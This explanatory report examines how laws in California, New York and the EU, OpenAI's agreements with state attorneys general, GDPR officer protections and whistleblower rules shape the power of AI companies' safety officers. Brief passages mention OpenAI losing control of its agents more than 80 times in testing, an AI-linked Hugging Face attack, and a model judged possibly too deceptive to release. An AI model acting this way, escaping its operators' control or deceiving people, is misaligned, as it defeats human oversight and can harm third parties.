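The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each of them must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, how it reviews safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how its internal governance ensures that it follows these processes.

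Each company decides its own governance, so a framework that lets the chief executive decide everything alone is as lawful as one that gives a safety officer a veto. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it.

The law helps an officer most when the company has promised something specific. If a framework requires the officer's signature before a launch, a chief executive who launches without it breaks the law as well as company policy, and the officer can point this out beforehand. OpenAI's own rules allow its leadership to overrule its safety advisers, so overruling them wouldn't be a violation.

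A company can also change its framework. It has to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but it can launch a model before doing so. It could relax a requirement on Monday, release a model that now complies on Tuesday and publish its justification a few weeks later. Having to justify the change in public is still some deterrent, especially if the company's own researchers will read the justification.

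Companies can also keep their most demanding promises out of the document that the state enforces. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with SB 53. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, considers this framework weaker than the Preparedness Framework and found that it omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical threshold. OpenAI could therefore break that commitment without necessarily violating its duty under SB 53 to follow its framework.

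The law fills part of this gap by barring large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company announces that its safeguards are sufficient after its safety officer has objected in writing, the objection could become evidence against the company. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to take the officer seriously before the launch.

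In February 2026, the Midas Project made the first public allegation under SB 53, accusing OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. No penalty appears to have followed.

The maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, would have been small for OpenAI, which by August 2026 was taking in that much about every 13 minutes. In the earlier worked example, a delay cost $100 million, so a single fine would barely affect the chief executive's decision. Many violations, or customers' reaction to a finding that the company had lied, could cost far more.

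California has so far relied on older laws for its largest case. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. If a court agrees, the company could be penalized for breaking a promise that SB 53 doesn't cover. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

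The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, but the court could count differently. An injunction that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more. The case could also bring out internal documents about who objected to what.

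### New York's law and the federal dispute

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The legislature first passed a tougher bill that would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A safety officer could have cited that prohibition regardless of the company's framework, but the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, dropped it.

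The final version also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law.

New York may eventually do more for safety officers than California because it is giving a regulator oversight of AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad powers for the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks, to write and enforce rules. The department's new AI office could strengthen safety officers' arguments, as bank supervisors do for risk officers, but only if it examines companies closely enough for executives to care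 about its opinion.

No federal law overrides these state laws. An executive order from December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has argued in a proposed policy statement that some of them conflict with federal rules. Neither is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which make up much of SB 53. In November, one of its sponsors outlined changes that would preserve state laws more protective than the bill.

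Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law as of early December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). In the autumn, leaders of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to "robust internal controls", CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The accord is voluntary, so a safety officer who cites it can only appeal to the chief executive's conscience or reputation.

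### The EU's rules on who is responsible

The European Union comes closest to regulating the safety officer's place in a company. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale catastrophes. Companies can follow a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

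Signatories to the safety chapter commit to assigning responsibility for risk at every level of the company. The chapter divides the work much like Schuett's three lines. A board committee or independent body oversees risk, and the executives who run research and products manage it. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors risk, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks the whole system. The executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development.

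Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic obviously fits that description, because both have tied their main safety post to research leadership. The companies may have assigned the Code's monitoring role to someone else, and the Code lets them adapt the arrangement to their models' risks.

Signatories also commit to giving the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team would have had a stronger case for its budget if this commitment had existed in 2023. But the Code doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto. Companies promise to go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, using criteria they write themselves.

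The EU's penalties are much larger than those in the US. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion, 3% is $1.2 billion, which is more than the delay costs in the worked example. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A signatory that breaks the Code doesn't automatically breach the Act, but it has to prove some other way that it complies.

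### OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California

In 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which would make it easier to raise money. Its parent is a Delaware nonprofit with charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states could have objected. They agreed not to object in exchange for commitments on safety.

The most important provision gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee a binding veto over releases. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the committee's authority to require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit release. The directors on the committee therefore don't have to show that a model crossed a threshold or that anyone broke the framework.

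OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) may give the committee an even stronger power. It calls for a contract granting the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If that right covers every major launch, OpenAI can't release a model until the committee agrees, whereas under the Preparedness Framework a launch goes ahead unless the directors step in. OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained which decisions it covers.

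Under the agreements, directors deciding on safety and security may also consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. In the worked example, a director who did this would delay a release at a risk above 0.02%, rather than at the company's threshold of 2%. However, a legal duty doesn't remove a director's own interests. Not For Private Gain points out that two directors who joined both boards in the past year run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

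The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has to be more independent than its other members, who can serve on both boards. He sits on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's, though he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The agreements also required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 seems to satisfy Delaware's version, since he is only an observer on the company's board. California's version refers to a "current" director, which is harder to apply to a newcomer.

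In 2025, Kolter declined to discuss with the Associated Press whether the committee had used its power, but he later testified in the Musk trial that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more information had ended up delaying a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best evidence so far that someone other than the chief executive can hold up a release at OpenAI. It also weakens a criticism by Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

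The testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed and for how long. If management already had doubts about those models, the committee's requests to delay them were a weak test of its power. It also isn't known whether the directors heard about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, which leaves the work to part-time directors.

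If OpenAI breaks the California agreement, the attorney general can take the company to the San Francisco Superior Court. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and OpenAI has to give the state advance notice before materially changing the committee's authority. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are all of humanity. Neither agreement gives the head of preparedness a right to enforce it or to address the committee, so a head of preparedness who is overruled still needs a director to find out about the disagreement.

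### The protected officer in EU privacy law

The EU already gives data protection officers, who oversee privacy within organisations, protection that AI safety officers lack. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint one. Under Article 38, an employer may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The employer must also provide the necessary resources and let the officer report directly to the highest level of management.

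A data protection officer has no veto. The company can reject the officer's advice, though European regulators recommend that it record why. But the officer is also the company's contact with the national data protection authority, and can consult it after losing an argument. The authority can ban a company from using personal data in a particular way.

Courts have enforced the protection against dismissal, partly by relying on national law. In 2018 Leistritz, a German manufacturer, dismissed its data protection officer less than six months after appointing her, saying it was reorganising and outsourcing the work. German law allows such a dismissal only for a serious reason, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Germany could be this strict. The GDPR alone might not have saved her job, because it prohibits dismissal only for performing the officer's tasks. A rule like the GDPR's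 for AI companies would have the same weakness, because an employer can usually find an organisational reason to move a safety officer to another job.

Data protection officers may have other jobs, as long as these don't create a conflict of interest. In 2020, Belgium's regulator fined a company €50,000 because its officer also ran the compliance, risk and audit departments, and so had to check his own decisions. A chief science officer who approves the release of his own laboratory's models would probably have a similar conflict.

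In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published a survey with more than 17,000 replies from data protection officers and their employers. Most officers said that their duties were clear and that nobody told them how to carry them out. But the regulators also found officers with too few resources, conflicting roles or no regular access to top management. Employers and officers may have described their arrangements too favourably, and the survey didn't measure whether protected officers prevented more privacy violations. So there is decent evidence that the law can protect an officer's job, but much less evidence that this protection changes what companies do.

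### Protection for staff who report a danger

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to silence criticism about risk, to set up anonymous ways to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

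SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include a head of preparedness and her testers. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people, so the law can protect an officer who warns of a danger too small to count under the company's framework.

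This protection doesn't cover other kinds of objection. Ryan Beiermeister's opposition to sexual content in ChatGPT would probably not have qualified. An officer who thought GPT-6.1 Astra was too deceptive to release would have had to connect the deception to a possible catastrophe. The law also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist, even after every other channel has failed.

Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. A complaint about a chief executive should therefore reach the board without going through the chief executive, which Anthropic's policy doesn't guarantee. But because reports may be shared only once a quarter, the complaint could reach the board after the launch.

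An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the company may have to pay her legal fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report contributed to her firing, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for a legitimate reason. This burden of proof would help an officer whose employer claims it fired her for misconduct. But a court case can take years, and winning it would not undo the release.

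Protections elsewhere are weaker or very recent. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A Utah bill would have given whistleblowers at AI companies a right to sue, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

No lawsuit by a safety officer under SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first 11 months. Staff may still have used the law without the public knowing, because their reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of these reports each year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).
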